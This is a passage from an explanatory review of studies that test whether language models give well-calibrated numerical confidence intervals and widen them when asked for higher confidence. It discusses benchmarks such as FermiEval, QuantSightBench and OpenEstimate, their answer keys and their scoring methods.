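Its coverage would be far too high, however. The answer key is also rounded, so the interval from 5 to 7 counts as correct for any quantity that rounds to 10⁵, 10⁶ or 10⁷. If the model's belief is sound, that happens more than 99% of the time, even when the prompt asked for only 90%. As long as the model and the answer key round in the same way, rounding can't turn a hit into a miss, because a quantity that lies between the two exact bounds will still lie between them, or on one of them, after all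 three are rounded. Rounding can therefore explain unchanged widths, but if it were the cause, coverage would be above the requested level, and GPT-4o-mini's coverage was near 60%.

Rounding also doesn't hide the widening on every question. If the same belief were centred on 6.5 instead of 6, the rounded bounds would be 6 and 7 at both 90% and 95%, then 5 and 8 at 99%. Over many questions with centres scattered between whole numbers, these differences average out, and the average rounded width grows by the same factor of 1.57 as the exact one, so the averages would have been worth publishing. The differences don't average out if a model first picks a whole number as its best guess and then adds whole steps on either side. Such a model could answer "one power either way" for a large range of confidence levels.

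### Rounding rules and wrong answers in the key

The model and the answer key may round differently. Under the rules of NC Science Olympiad (2020), the competition's North Carolina branch, a number rounds up to the next power of ten if its leading digit is 5 or more. So 4,000 rounds down to 10³, even though it is closer to 10⁴ on a logarithmic scale, where the halfway point is about 3,160. FermiEval's prompt doesn't mention this rule. A model that knew a quantity was 4,000 could reasonably give 4 for both bounds, which would count as a miss because the key's answer would be 3.

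This affects quantities whose leading part is between 3.16 and 5. If quantities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 20% fall in this range. Even a model that knew every answer, gave a single power of ten each time and always rounded logarithmically would therefore have coverage of about 80%. The loss would be much smaller for a model that gave wider intervals, since only answers right next to the lower bound would be affected.

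Some answers in the key are also wrong, including the one for the pennies. Pennsylvania covers about 119,000 square kilometres, and a penny is 19.05 millimetres across. In a square grid, each penny takes up 3.63 square centimetres, so covering the state would take about 330 trillion pennies, or 3.3 × 10¹⁴. Packing them more tightly raises the number to about 380 trillion. Under the competition's rule, the correct answer is 14 in either case, but the key has 13, or ten trillion. A model that worked this out and answered "14 to 15" would be marked wrong.

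Sentinel's *REALFP* (2026), a page reporting a recent model's scores on a different set of Fermi questions, warns that the official answers there are sometimes wrong too. It mentions a physics question whose answer rests on the wrong formula.

These errors make FermiEval's coverage figures somewhat too low, but they are unlikely to account for most of the gap. For a model with true coverage of 99% to score 64%, the key would have to be wrong on at least 35% of the questions, by enough to fall outside the model's intervals. Epstein and colleagues also constructed ranges from the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini assigned to different exponents. At the 99% level, those ranges contained the key's answer 90% of the time, so the same model could do much better against the same key.

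Errors in the answer key would not by themselves keep coverage flat as the requested confidence rises. If a tenth of the key's answers were badly wrong, coverage would be lower at every confidence level, but a model that widened its intervals would still capture more of the remaining nine tenths.

### Small models, even in 2025

Epstein and colleagues call the commercial models they tested "frontier" models, but also describe them as small and cost-effective. More capable models were already available. According to a table by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, about two months before FermiEval appeared. FermiEval confirms that GPT-4o-mini's coverage also stays flat on other questions and with a cleaner prompt, and adds a few more small models to the evidence.

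It isn't clear which Grok model was among them. Grok-3-mini appears in the description of the experiment, but the table of scores and its discussion list a version of Grok 4 Fast that answers without a separate reasoning stage. Readers therefore can't safely attribute the "Grok" results to either model. This matters to anyone asking whether reasoning helps, because the 256-token limit already left the models little room to reason.

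No one seems to have published a rerun of FermiEval with stronger models, but similar tests suggest that newer models are still overprecise. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to estimate population statistics, such as how common a health condition is. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time. In *CausalDS* (2026), where models analyse data to estimate the effect of one variable on another, the 95% intervals of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra contained the right answer 46% of the time.

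Those figures come from a single requested confidence level, so they don't show whether the models would have widened their intervals for a higher one. Qin and Andriushchenko varied the level for three models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. All three gave wider intervals when the prompt asked for more confidence, but the intervals were still too narrow.

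## Do newer models widen their intervals when asked for more confidence?

Qin and Andriushchenko observed the widening in what seems to be the only published experiment to vary the requested confidence level for recent models. They asked for 80, 90 and 95% intervals from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the strongest models at the end of 2025. The experiment is a small part of QuantSightBench, their forecasting test, published in April 2026. Most of the test measures how narrow eleven models' intervals are at a single level, 90%.

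### A test made from news articles

An automated pipeline generated the 1,000 questions from news articles. Their resolution dates fall between September 2025 and January 2026, and Qin and Andriushchenko tested only models with a documented knowledge cutoff before September 2025. About a quarter of the questions concern business, finance and technology. The rest cover topics such as politics, transport, crime and sport.

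The models answered in three settings: with the question alone, with some background added, or with the option to search about 320,000 news articles from January to August 2025. In the published examples, the background gives little information. For the silver question, it explains that the market runs a deficit when demand exceeds supply, but gives no past figures.

The prompt for the search setting asks for a median and the lower and upper bounds of an interval at the chosen confidence level, such as 90%. It contains no formula for the bounds, so it avoids the possible contradiction in Bahaj and colleagues' prompts.

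Some of the questions are not real forecasts. Qin and Andriushchenko give three examples, and the answers to at least two were public before September 2025. One is how much climate finance developed nations have agreed to provide each year by 2035. Governments settled on 300 billion dollars in November 2024. The other is how many people died in the Air India crash of June 2025, which officials had put at 260 by July. A model that has the figure, from training or from a search, can correctly give an interval with almost no width at any confidence level. Such questions raise coverage and make intervals appear to widen less, on average, when more confidence is requested.

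### How narrow were the 90% intervals?

No model reached 90% coverage with news search. The paper's text gives figures for eight of the eleven.

| Model | Coverage at 90% |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

If the errors followed a bell curve, Gemini 3.1 Pro's intervals would have to be about 1.3 times as wide to reach 90% coverage, and DeepSeek v3.2's about 1.9 times. Each model's coverage rate has a standard error of 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points, so the order of the top three could be due to chance, but the gap between them and the last two is too large to be.

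News search helped GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2 most. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had lower coverage with search than with background text alone, by 1 to 5 points depending on how much reasoning the background-text runs allowed. Coverage falls if the extra information narrows a model's interval by more than it improves the guess.

Coverage was also lower for larger quantities. Most models had coverage above 80% when the true answer was between 1 and 10. For answers above 100,000, most models were below 65% and several were below 50%. Logarithmic interval scores, for which lower is better, rose above 10 for most models on very large quantities and reached 23.7 for Gemini 3 Pro, while GPT-5.4 averaged 7.32 over all questions.

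Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models struggle with scale, but part of the pattern may come from grouping the questions by their answers. An outcome that turns out much larger than expected moves into a higher group and is also more likely to lie above the interval, so even a calibrated forecaster would do somewhat worse in the highest group. This effect is unlikely to explain a fall of 15 points or more, though, because the groups mostly separate different kinds of quantity, such as deaths in a crash and a company's sales.

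### Did the models allow for harder questions?

All the models gave wider intervals where their errors were larger, which Qin and Andriushchenko take as a sign that models adjust to the difficulty of a question. But this pattern could appear without any adjustment, because they divide both the width and the error by the true answer. Suppose a model answers "80 to 120" to two questions whose true answers are 100 and 25. The interval is the same, but the relative width rises from 0.4 to 1.6 and the relative error from 0 to 3.

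The calculation also uses the midpoint of the interval as the model's estimate, even though the prompt asked for a median. For an interval of 1 to 100, the midpoint is 50.5. If the model's median and the true value are both 10, the midpoint still has a relative error of about 4 because the interval is wide.

Over all models, coverage fell from about 86% on questions where the model searched once to 65% where it searched five times. Qin and Andriushchenko attribute this to models searching more when the question was harder. If so, the models may have widened their intervals on hard questions, but not nearly enough.

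### Does more reasoning help?

Many recent models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much they reason before answering. Qin and Andriushchenko varied it for four models, using background text and a requested confidence level of 90%. The table shows coverage, with the interval score in brackets.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% (7.43) | 78.4% (6.97) | 76.0% (7.42) |
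| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% (7.45) | 69.7% (7.05) | 72.6% (6.74) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% (8.35) | 71.4% (8.12) | 72.7% (7.80) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% (8.62) | not available | 65.0% (8.29) |

Only Opus 4.5 clearly improved. Its coverage rose by 7 points, which is more than three times the standard error of the difference if the runs were independent. The other three models changed by amounts small enough to be chance, although comparing the runs question by question might show otherwise. Hobor and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from more reasoning in their test on population statistics.

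Qin and Andriushchenko say Opus 4.5's intervals are sharper and better calibrated at high effort. The score can't show that the intervals are sharper, because it also improves when they miss less often or by less, even if they are no narrower. They also varied reasoning effort and the requested confidence level in separate experiments, so their results don't show whether a model responds more strongly to the requested level when it reasons more.

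### Intervals at 80, 90 and 95%

The experiment that varied the requested confidence level also used background text. Qin and Andriushchenko plot the interval widths and coverage without listing the values, and they describe only the direction of the results. The intervals widened as the requested level rose, but coverage was too low at all three levels, and the shortfall grew with the level. The paper doesn't compare the widths with those expected under any particular distribution of belief. If a model's belief were normally distributed, its 95% interval should be 1.53 times as wide as its 80% interval.

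They call the widening insufficient because coverage stayed below the requested level, but overprecision alone could explain that. The growing shortfall is better evidence of how models respond to the request. The table shows an imaginary model whose errors follow a bell curve. Its coverage is 70% when 90% is requested, about the same as Opus 4.5 with background text, and it widens its intervals by one of three amounts.

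| Width at 95% compared with 80% | Coverage at 80% | Coverage at 90% | Coverage at 95% | Shortfall at the three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.53 times (full response) | 58% | 70% | 78% | 22, 20 and 17 points |
| 1.24 times (partial response) | 64% | 70% | 74% | 16, 20 and 21 points |
| The same (no response) | 70% | 70% | 70% | 10, 20 and 25 points |

If a model fully adjusts the width of its intervals to the requested confidence level, the shortfall in coverage shrinks as that level rises. The shortfall grows only if the 95% intervals are less than about 1.4 times as wide as the 80% intervals. Under these assumptions, the three models widened their intervals when asked for more confidence, but not enough.

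The errors probably don't follow a bell curve, though. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-5.1 had 78% coverage and an interval score of 6.97. If its errors followed a bell curve and the scores use natural logarithms, its upper bounds would have to be about 44 times its lower bounds on average. More likely, the intervals were much narrower and some of the misses were enormous. Even a full widening by a factor of 1.53 might then add fewer than 15 points of coverage, because many answers would lie far outside both the original and the widened intervals. The shortfall would grow even though the model had responded properly.

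So the experiment shows that the models widen their intervals when asked for more confidence, but not whether they widen them enough. The ratio of the 95% width to the 80% width for each question would settle that. Average widths would be less reliable, especially if Qin and Andriushchenko again divided each width by the true answer, because a few questions with very small answers could then dominate the average.

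### Why the scores don't settle it

The interval score improved at higher confidence levels for GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5 but got worse for Gemini 3 Pro. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest that Gemini 3 Pro widened its intervals less efficiently. But the score's penalty for a miss is four times as large at 95% confidence as at 80%, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster with normally distributed beliefs would score a third worse at 95% than at 80%.

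The improved scores are harder to explain. If the penalty quadrupled between 80% and 95%, a model could improve its score only by cutting the average distance between its intervals and the true values to less than a quarter of what it was at 80%, counting intervals that contain the true value as zero. Such a large drop is hard to reconcile with coverage that fell further below its target.

Qin and Andriushchenko may have used the same multiplier at all three confidence levels. Their formula ties the multiplier to the level, but they don't state which multipliers they used in this comparison. With a fixed multiplier, widening the intervals would normally improve an overprecise model's score, as it did for GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5.

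But then Gemini 3 Pro's score should have improved too. With a multiplier of 20, moving both bounds outwards by one unit adds 2 to the score and takes off 20 for every question where the truth is still outside. Gemini 3 Pro missed about 35% of the questions at 90%, so a small widening would have taken about 7 points per unit off its average score and added 2. Its score could have got worse only if it mainly widened intervals that already contained the answer, or made a few much worse guesses at the higher levels. Neither way of calculating the score easily explains all three models' results, so the scores are poor evidence of how well the models responded.

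### Adding a level to the prompt

In a second experiment, Qin and Andriushchenko tested two newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with news search. They compared a prompt that requested 90% intervals with one that gave no confidence level.

| Model | Coverage, no level | Coverage, 90% requested | Score, no level | Score, 90% requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 75.3% | 11.44 | 7.32 |
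| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.0% | 73.6% | 10.71 | 7.00 |

Coverage rose by about 7 points for both models, more than three times the standard error even if the runs were independent. If errors followed a bell curve, this would correspond to intervals about 15% wider. The scores suggest a larger change on the questions that the models had missed. If GPT-5.4's intervals became no narrower on average and both runs used the 90% penalty, a score improvement of 4.12 would require the average distance between its intervals and the truth to fall by at least 0.2 on the logarithmic scale. Averaged over the 32% of questions that it missed when no confidence level was specified, that would bring the nearer bound closer to the truth by a factor of almost two. A few extreme misses may account for much of this change.

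Qin and Andriushchenko describe the intervals as less calibrated when the prompt gives no confidence level, but without a level there is no target coverage to judge them against. A range of one standard deviation on either side of the best guess, a common way to express uncertainty, should contain the truth about 68% of the time. If a model interpreted the request as asking for that range, coverage of 67 or 68% would be right.

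The result still shows that the confidence level in the prompt affected the intervals, but not that the models can follow different levels, because mentioning any percentage might make a model more careful. Requesting 50% would test this, since the intervals should then be narrower than when the prompt gave no level.

### What is left of the 2025 conclusion?

These results contradict the general claim that language models cannot adjust their confidence when instructed to. The claim may still be true of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, which Qin and Andriushchenko didn't test. The difference between these two models and newer ones may also be smaller than it looks. The flat coverage that Bahaj and colleagues and Epstein and colleagues measured in 2025 makes it very unlikely that GPT-4o-mini responds fully to the instruction, but is compatible with a weak response.

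The way Bahaj and colleagues measured width can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o-mini's coverage stayed flat too.

The type of question may explain more. Forecasts should produce more near misses than exam questions, so the same widening would raise coverage more. This could make newer models look more responsive than GPT-4o-mini when judged by coverage, but it can't explain why their intervals got wider.

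The prompts differed as well. QuantSightBench gives the model some background, and its search prompt asks for a median along with the two bounds. Stating a median might lead a model to place the bounds more deliberately, though nobody seems to have tested this for requested confidence levels. The background is a less likely cause, judging by the published examples, which contain no figures a model could use to work out a range.

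The most plausible explanation is that GPT-5.1, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro are far more capable than GPT-4o-mini, and that their developers trained them to reason before answering. Reasoning alone is probably not enough, since GPT-4o-mini's coverage stayed flat even when Bahaj and colleagues told it to reason step by step.

A direct comparison would be easy to run. GPT-4o-mini could answer the QuantSightBench questions at 80% and 95% confidence, and GPT-5.1 could answer the exam questions from 2025 at the same two levels. If GPT-4o-mini widened its intervals on the forecasts, the questions or the prompt would explain the contrast. If only GPT-5.1 widened its intervals, on both sets of questions, the model would explain it.

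### Models released since mid-2026

No published experiment seems to have varied the requested confidence level for any model released since the middle of 2026. *CausalDS* tests some of these models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but requests only 95% intervals. On both of its exams, fewer than 95% of the intervals contained the true value. In about three quarters of the misses, the interval was centred close to the true value but too narrow to include it, so the main fault was overprecision rather than a bad estimate.

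Adding a 99% level to *CausalDS* would be simple, but it would test calculation rather than judgement. The models there analyse data by writing and running code. If the code multiplies a standard error by 1.96 to get a 95% interval, the model only has to change that number to 2.58 to get a 99% one. A model could do this correctly and still fail to adjust a range it has to judge for itself, such as one for next year's silver deficit.

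Any such test would also need repeated runs. When the twelve models in *CausalDS* repeated the same tasks, their interval scores varied 10 to 100 times as much as the errors of their point estimates. On one task, GPT-6 Astra's interval scored 0.22 in the first run, 10 in the second and 0.23 in the third (lower is better). If a model answered only once at each confidence level, variation this large could easily hide its response to the requested level on an individual question, or be mistaken for one.

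*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) uses a separate predictor to estimate, from the model's internal activity, the range in which the model's own answers will fall. The paper reports results at 50, 90 and 95%, but the prompts did not request these levels.

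## How much does the shortfall depend on the question?

Bahaj and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for 95% intervals, which contained 21% of the answers on FinQA and 67% on MMLU. The model and prompt were the same, so the difference came from the questions. Results vary even more across other studies. In one, most models' 95% intervals missed more than half the answers, while in another, GPT-4o's 80% intervals contained close to 80% of them.

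### Eleven models on population statistics

The lowest figures come from the test that Hobor and colleagues published in April 2026. They took 100 questions from each of four sources: a personality survey, the US health survey NHANES, a collection of national health statistics, and data from the jobs site Glassdoor. The answers have to be worked out from the raw data, so a model can't simply recall a published number. For each question, the model gives a best estimate and a 95% interval.

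No model's intervals contained more than 44% of the true values at any level of reasoning effort. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained 42.6%, GPT-5.2's contained 20.0%, and those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than Opus, contained 9.5%.

Much of this gap seems to come from differences in accuracy. Averaged over the three effort levels, the median error of the best estimates was about 23% of the true value for Opus 4.5, 49% for GPT-5.2 and 91% for Haiku 4.5. If the errors follow a bell curve and all three models give intervals of the same width relative to the true value, the width that gives Opus 4.5 its coverage of 42.6% would give GPT-5.2 about 21% and Haiku 4.5 about 11%, which is close to what they had. This rough calculation suggests that the less accurate models gave intervals about as wide as Opus 4.5's, though they would have needed intervals two to four times as wide to match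 its coverage.

The wording of the questions may have contributed to the shortfall. One question was what percentage of people from Germany are "extremely high in Conscientiousness", which as printed doesn't define "extremely high". On a bell curve, the answer is 16% if the phrase means more than one standard deviation above average, and 2% if it means more than two. A careful forecaster would give an interval that covers both readings or ask which one is meant. Some models did ask, and Hobor and colleagues counted those replies as invalid, although they describe asking as appropriate when a model is truly unsure.

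The same question asks for a "95% confidence interval", which in a survey report usually reflects sampling error. A model imitating such reports would give a narrow range even if its estimate of the percentage was rough.

### A wrong centre and too little width

An interval can miss because its centre is far from the truth or because it is too narrow for an otherwise good estimate. The first problem appears in the NHANES questions, where the models' median prediction was 18.0% and the median true value was 40.3%.

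Hobor and colleagues don't publish individual intervals, so the two examples here are made up. In both, the true value is 40.3%. In the first, a model answers 18%, with an interval of 13 to 23%. Doubling the width gives 8 to 28%, which still misses. An interval centred on 18% would have to run from zero to just over 40% to include the true value, and a reader would learn little more from it than that the condition affects a minority of people. In the second, the model answers 38%, and an interval of the original width, 33 to 43%, contains the true value.

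In the second example, the model answers 38%, with an interval of 36.5 to 39.5%. That is about the margin of error for a survey of 4,000 people. The estimate is good, but the interval misses the true value by 0.8 points, and doubling its width to 35 to 41% is enough to include it. If the true value came from a sample of 500 people, even a model that knew the exact percentage in the population would need a margin of about 4 points to allow for chance in the sample.

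Both models are overprecise if they answer many questions this way, since an interval should allow for its centre being wrong. But the best correction differs. For example, a model's estimates might be 22 points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points in the errors, while the model gives every estimate a margin of 10 points on either side.

| Correction | Margin on either side | Coverage |
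|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points | 11% |
| Double the width | 20 points | 42% |
| Raise every estimate by 22 points | 10 points | 68% |
| Raise the estimates and double the width | 20 points | 95% |
| Widen until coverage is 95% | 38 points | 95% |

Widening the intervals without moving their centres can repair the coverage, but it leaves them almost twice as wide as they need to be. Hobor and colleagues' own correction, conformal prediction, has this drawback because it sets the width using the model's errors on questions with known answers but leaves the centre where the model put it.

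The direction of the misses helps to tell the two problems apart. If the intervals are only too narrow, the true value should fall above them about as often as below, but if the estimates are consistently too low, most of the missed values will lie above the intervals. Hobor and colleagues report overall coverage but not how many true values fell on each side.

Hobor and colleagues compare the models' estimates with a simple rule that answers 50% to every question about a percentage. The models were closer to the truth than this rule 60.9% of the time on NHANES, compared with 88.9% on the personality questions. They beat the rule 97.5% of the time for health conditions affecting fewer than 20% of people, but only 57.8% of the time for those affecting more than half. Hobor and colleagues suggest that models fall back on low figures when they are unsure about health statistics. The medians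 support this, but the win rates are weaker evidence because the rule is much easier to beat on rare conditions. Any estimate below 50% beats it if the true figure is 10%, but the estimate has to be between 50% and 70% if the true figure is 60%.

### Wider intervals without better coverage

With more reasoning effort, the models gave wider intervals relative to their estimates (p = 0.001), but coverage did not change significantly (p = 0.25). Hobor and colleagues conclude that extra reasoning doesn't improve calibration. The widening could have had little effect on coverage if it was small or if most of the missed values were far outside the intervals.

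But the models did not answer the same questions at each effort level. At low effort, DeepSeek-Reasoner gave no valid answer to 88.8% of the questions because it ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning. Its median error was 5.9% on the rest, and rose to 24.2% at high effort, where it answered every question. Gemini 3 Pro also answered more questions at high effort and had larger errors. The additional questions were probably harder, which would explain wider intervals and could hide an improvement in coverage on the others. Comparing only the questions a model answered at every effort level would remove this problem.

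Reasoning improved the estimates themselves most clearly in GPT-5.2. Its median error fell from 71% at low reasoning effort to 39% at medium, and hardly changed from medium to high.

Web search did not reliably help either. In a small trial with 25 questions from each source, it more than doubled Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error and raised Gemini 3 Pro's by 77%. GPT-5.2's median error fell by about half, but with only 32 questions, the drop could have been chance.

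### Asking for a whole distribution

In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked models for a complete probability distribution instead of an interval at a fixed confidence level. The model chooses the distribution's shape, such as a bell curve, and the numbers that set its centre and spread. The researchers can then calculate an interval at any confidence level, so the prompt contains no percentage for the model to follow or ignore.

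The test has 178 questions: 74 on health from NHANES, 61 on company finance from the database PitchBook, and 43 on jobs and pay from Glassdoor. Many are about narrow groups, such as the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Renda and colleagues picked the conditions at random but kept only those that moved the average by at least 5%. This makes the test harder than it looks, because if most such conditions make little difference, a model's intervals could be the right width for conditions picked purely at random and still be too narrow for the ones that were kept.

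The calibration check divided each distribution into four parts to which the model had given equal probability. If the model were well calibrated, the true value would fall into each part a quarter of the time. For every model family, the true value fell into the lowest part too often, which means that the estimates tended to be too high. On company finance, it also fell into the highest part too often, as expected when distributions are too narrow.

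Whether the models' distributions were too narrow, and by how much, varied by subject. On company finance, even for the best models, a range had to extend about three standard deviations on either side of the central estimate to contain 80% of true values. For a calibrated normal distribution, 1.28 would be enough, so these distributions should have been more than twice as wide. The same models were also overconfident on health, but less so. On jobs and pay, their distributions were wider than their errors justified.

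The models were not more accurate on pay. Renda and colleagues built a baseline distribution for each question from five records drawn at random from the relevant group, such as five job postings. They scored the baseline and the models' distributions with the continuous ranked probability score, which measures how far a whole distribution is from the truth, penalising both a wrong centre and a badly chosen spread. Lower scores are better. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 2.42 times as high as the baseline on jobs and pay, 1.17 times on health and 1.01 times on company finance, so it did worst, relative to the baseline, on the subject where models were least overprecise. This is probably partly because salaries vary much less than company funding, so five job postings are a better guide to the average salary than five companies are to average funding.

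Both tests included questions from NHANES, but the models' estimates were too high in Renda and colleagues' test and far too low in Hobor and colleagues' test. The two tests used different models and different questions. One test's questions are largely about averages, such as weight or cholesterol in particular groups, while the other's are partly about how common a condition or habit is. A correction that raised every health estimate would help on Hobor and colleagues' test but make the errors worse on Renda and colleagues' test.

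Renda and colleagues also tried to improve the distributions that o4-mini and GPT-4o gave by varying the role given in the system prompt, o4-mini's reasoning effort, and GPT-4o's temperature, which controls how random its answers are. They also compared asking for the distribution's parameters directly, for a mean and standard deviation, and for five percentiles. None of these changes made a meaningful difference to accuracy or calibration.

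In the percentile format, the model gives the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles, so each answer contains both a 50% and a 90% interval. Comparing their widths would show whether the model can at least get the two in the right proportion, although it might just copy the examples in the prompt. One example, for a city's summer temperature, has a 50% interval of 24 to 28 degrees and a 90% interval of 22 to 30. The prompt calls this a normal distribution, but the 90% interval is only twice as wide as the 50% interval, when it should be 2.44 times as wide. A model that copied these proportions would make its 90% intervals too narrow.

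### Stock returns with the past data supplied

A model can be close to calibrated when the prompt contains the right data, as an early result from September 2024 shows. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues gave GPT-4o between five and ten years of monthly returns for an unnamed stock. They asked for next month's expected return, a low figure that the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. The low and high figures are the bounds of an 80% interval.

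Across 10,000 such forecasts, the intervals contained 76.9% of the actual returns. Another 10.4% were below the interval and 12.7% were above it, when each figure should have been 10%. If returns followed a bell curve, intervals about 7% wider would have contained the intended 80%.

GPT-4o didn't need much judgement to do this well. Using the 10th and 90th percentiles of the past returns as the bounds would have given coverage of 79.0%. GPT-4o seems to have done something similar for its lower bounds, since the past returns and the month of the forecast together explained 94% of the variation in those bounds. Its upper bounds followed the past returns less closely. They averaged 11.9%, compared with 14.5% for the 90th percentile of past returns, which explains why more of the misses were on the high side.

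The central forecasts were less accurate. GPT-4o's forecasts averaged a 2.2% return, about twice the 1.15% that the stocks earned. But an error of about one percentage point matters little when the average interval is 23 points wide.

Chen and colleagues conclude that language models judge risk better than people do. They compare these results with a survey by Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, in which company executives' 80% intervals contained the actual return only 36% of the time. The tasks were too different for this comparison to support their conclusion. The executives forecast the return of the whole stock market, while GPT-4o forecast the returns of individual stocks and was given their past returns. Many executives were also forecasting the same market return, so one unexpected crash could make many of their intervals wrong at once.

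The narrow intervals in *CausalDS* show that access to data doesn't guarantee good coverage either. A stock's past returns directly show how much its monthly return varies, but the uncertainty of a causal estimate also depends on whether the analysis makes the right assumptions, and the data may not show whether it does.

### Too sure on hard questions, not sure enough on easy ones

Psychologists have long known that people are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues found the same pattern in eleven language models. They preregistered their study, committing to a plan of analysis before collecting the data, but they analysed the effect across different tests only afterwards.

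The study measured verbalized confidence and did not ask for intervals. Overall, the models stated 88% and were right 79% of the time, but the average hides large differences between tests. These are the results of two OpenAI models on four of them:

| Test | GPT-4o: correct | GPT-4o: stated | o3: correct | o3: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic problems (LSAT) | 36% | 86% | 97% | 82% |
| True-or-false questions (BoolQ) | 85% | 93% | 86% | 83% |
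| Reading comprehension (SAT) | 93% | 79% | 98% | 76% |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 97% | 92% | 98% | 83% |

GPT-4o was overconfident by 50 points on the logic problems and underconfident by 14 points on reading comprehension. The same logic problems were easy for the reasoning model o3, which was underconfident on them, so a question's difficulty depends partly on the model.

A simple explanation is that stated confidence varies less than accuracy. Across these four tests, GPT-4o's accuracy varied by 61 points, while its confidence varied by only 14. Any forecaster who always states a confidence near 85% will be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

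Likewise, if a model's interval widths vary less than its errors from one subject to another, coverage will be too low on hard subjects and may be too high on easy ones. This fits the estimate that Haiku 4.5's intervals were about as wide as Opus 4.5's despite errors four times as large. It also fits the QuantSightBench finding that coverage was lowest where models searched most. GPT-4o-mini's coverage of 69% on MMLU, when Bahaj and colleagues requested 60%, could be an example of coverage that is too high on easy subjects.

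LifeEval, the test of predicted ages at death, gives the cleanest evidence because life tables determine how hard each question is. When the guess had to be within one year of the truth, the models' average stated probability of being right was 34.2%, and the actual probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, the stated probability averaged 80.5%, and the actual probability was 92.0%.

Michael and colleagues also measured how fast overconfidence grew as questions became harder. On their scale, 0 means stated confidence falls exactly as fast as the chance of being right, and 1 means it doesn't fall at all. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, so its confidence was almost the same however hard the question was. GPT-4o scored 0.604. The five reasoning models averaged 0.168, and the best, DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.053.

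Some of the reasoning models may have reproduced memorised values from the life tables. Michael and colleagues used another language model to check for this, and it found clear use of specific table values in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in only one of the 751 answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7. Claude Sonnet 3.7 still scored 0.180, so memorised tables can't explain the whole difference.

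## Do models hold more information about their uncertainty than their intervals show?

GPT-4o-mini's coverage on FermiEval stayed near 60% whether the prompt requested 90% or 99%. Either the model had no usable information about how far off its estimates might be, or its intervals didn't reflect the information it had. Models often give wider intervals on harder questions, which hints at the second explanation but could have other causes. Researchers can also look for this information without requesting an interval, by reading the probabilities that a model assigns to different answers, examining its internal activity, or asking for a single estimate many times and seeing how much the answers vary.

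### A range built from token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a short number) at a time. Before writing each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Epstein and colleagues used these probabilities to build ranges for GPT-4o-mini on FermiEval. They couldn't do the same for Claude 3.5 Haiku or Grok because those models' interfaces don't provide enough of the probabilities.

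They told GPT-4o-mini to reply with only a whole-number exponent, so that its first token would normally be the answer. They kept the whole numbers among the most probable first tokens and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 100%. They added exponents, starting with the most probable, until the total probability exceeded the target, and used the lowest and highest as the bounds.

One FermiEval question asks how many pounds of ants there are on Earth. Suppose the whole numbers have a combined probability of 0.80, with 0.44 on the exponent 11. Dividing 0.44 by 0.80 gives 11 a share of 55%. The rest of this made-up distribution looks like this:

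| Exponent | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 55% | 55% |
| 12 | 20% | 75% |
| 10 | 14% | 89% |
| 13 | 6% | 95% |
| 9 | 3% | 98% |
| 14 | 1.5% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 0.5% | 100% |

The probabilities of the first three exponents add up to just under 90%, so the 90% range also includes 13 and runs from 10¹⁰ to 10¹³. The 99% range includes six exponents and runs from 10⁹ to 10¹⁴. It always includes every exponent in the 90% range, so it can never be narrower. The model produces one set of probabilities without being given either percentage, so the widening comes entirely from the researchers' arithmetic.

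### What the probabilities added for GPT-4o-mini

These ranges contained the answer far more often than the intervals that the model stated. Lower scores are better.

| Level | Coverage, stated | Coverage, token probabilities | Score, stated | Score, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.92 | 33.32 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.58 | 52.70 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.57 | 191.03 |

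So GPT-4o-mini gave some probability to many correct exponents that its stated intervals left out. The new ranges were still overprecise, most of all at the 99% confidence level, where they missed 10% of the answers instead of 1%.

At 90% confidence, the score got worse even though coverage rose by 22 points, so the ranges must have been much wider than the stated intervals, or the remaining misses much larger. If the ranges spanned three powers of ten on average, for example, each miss would have been about ten powers of ten away.

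Negative exponents may explain misses that large. A reply of −8 usually begins with the minus sign as a separate token, so the first token doesn't show whether the exponent is −8 or −20. Epstein and colleagues don't say how they handled this. If they dropped the minus sign, the ranges would have missed almost every negative answer at every level, which would also help explain why coverage stopped rising at about 90%.

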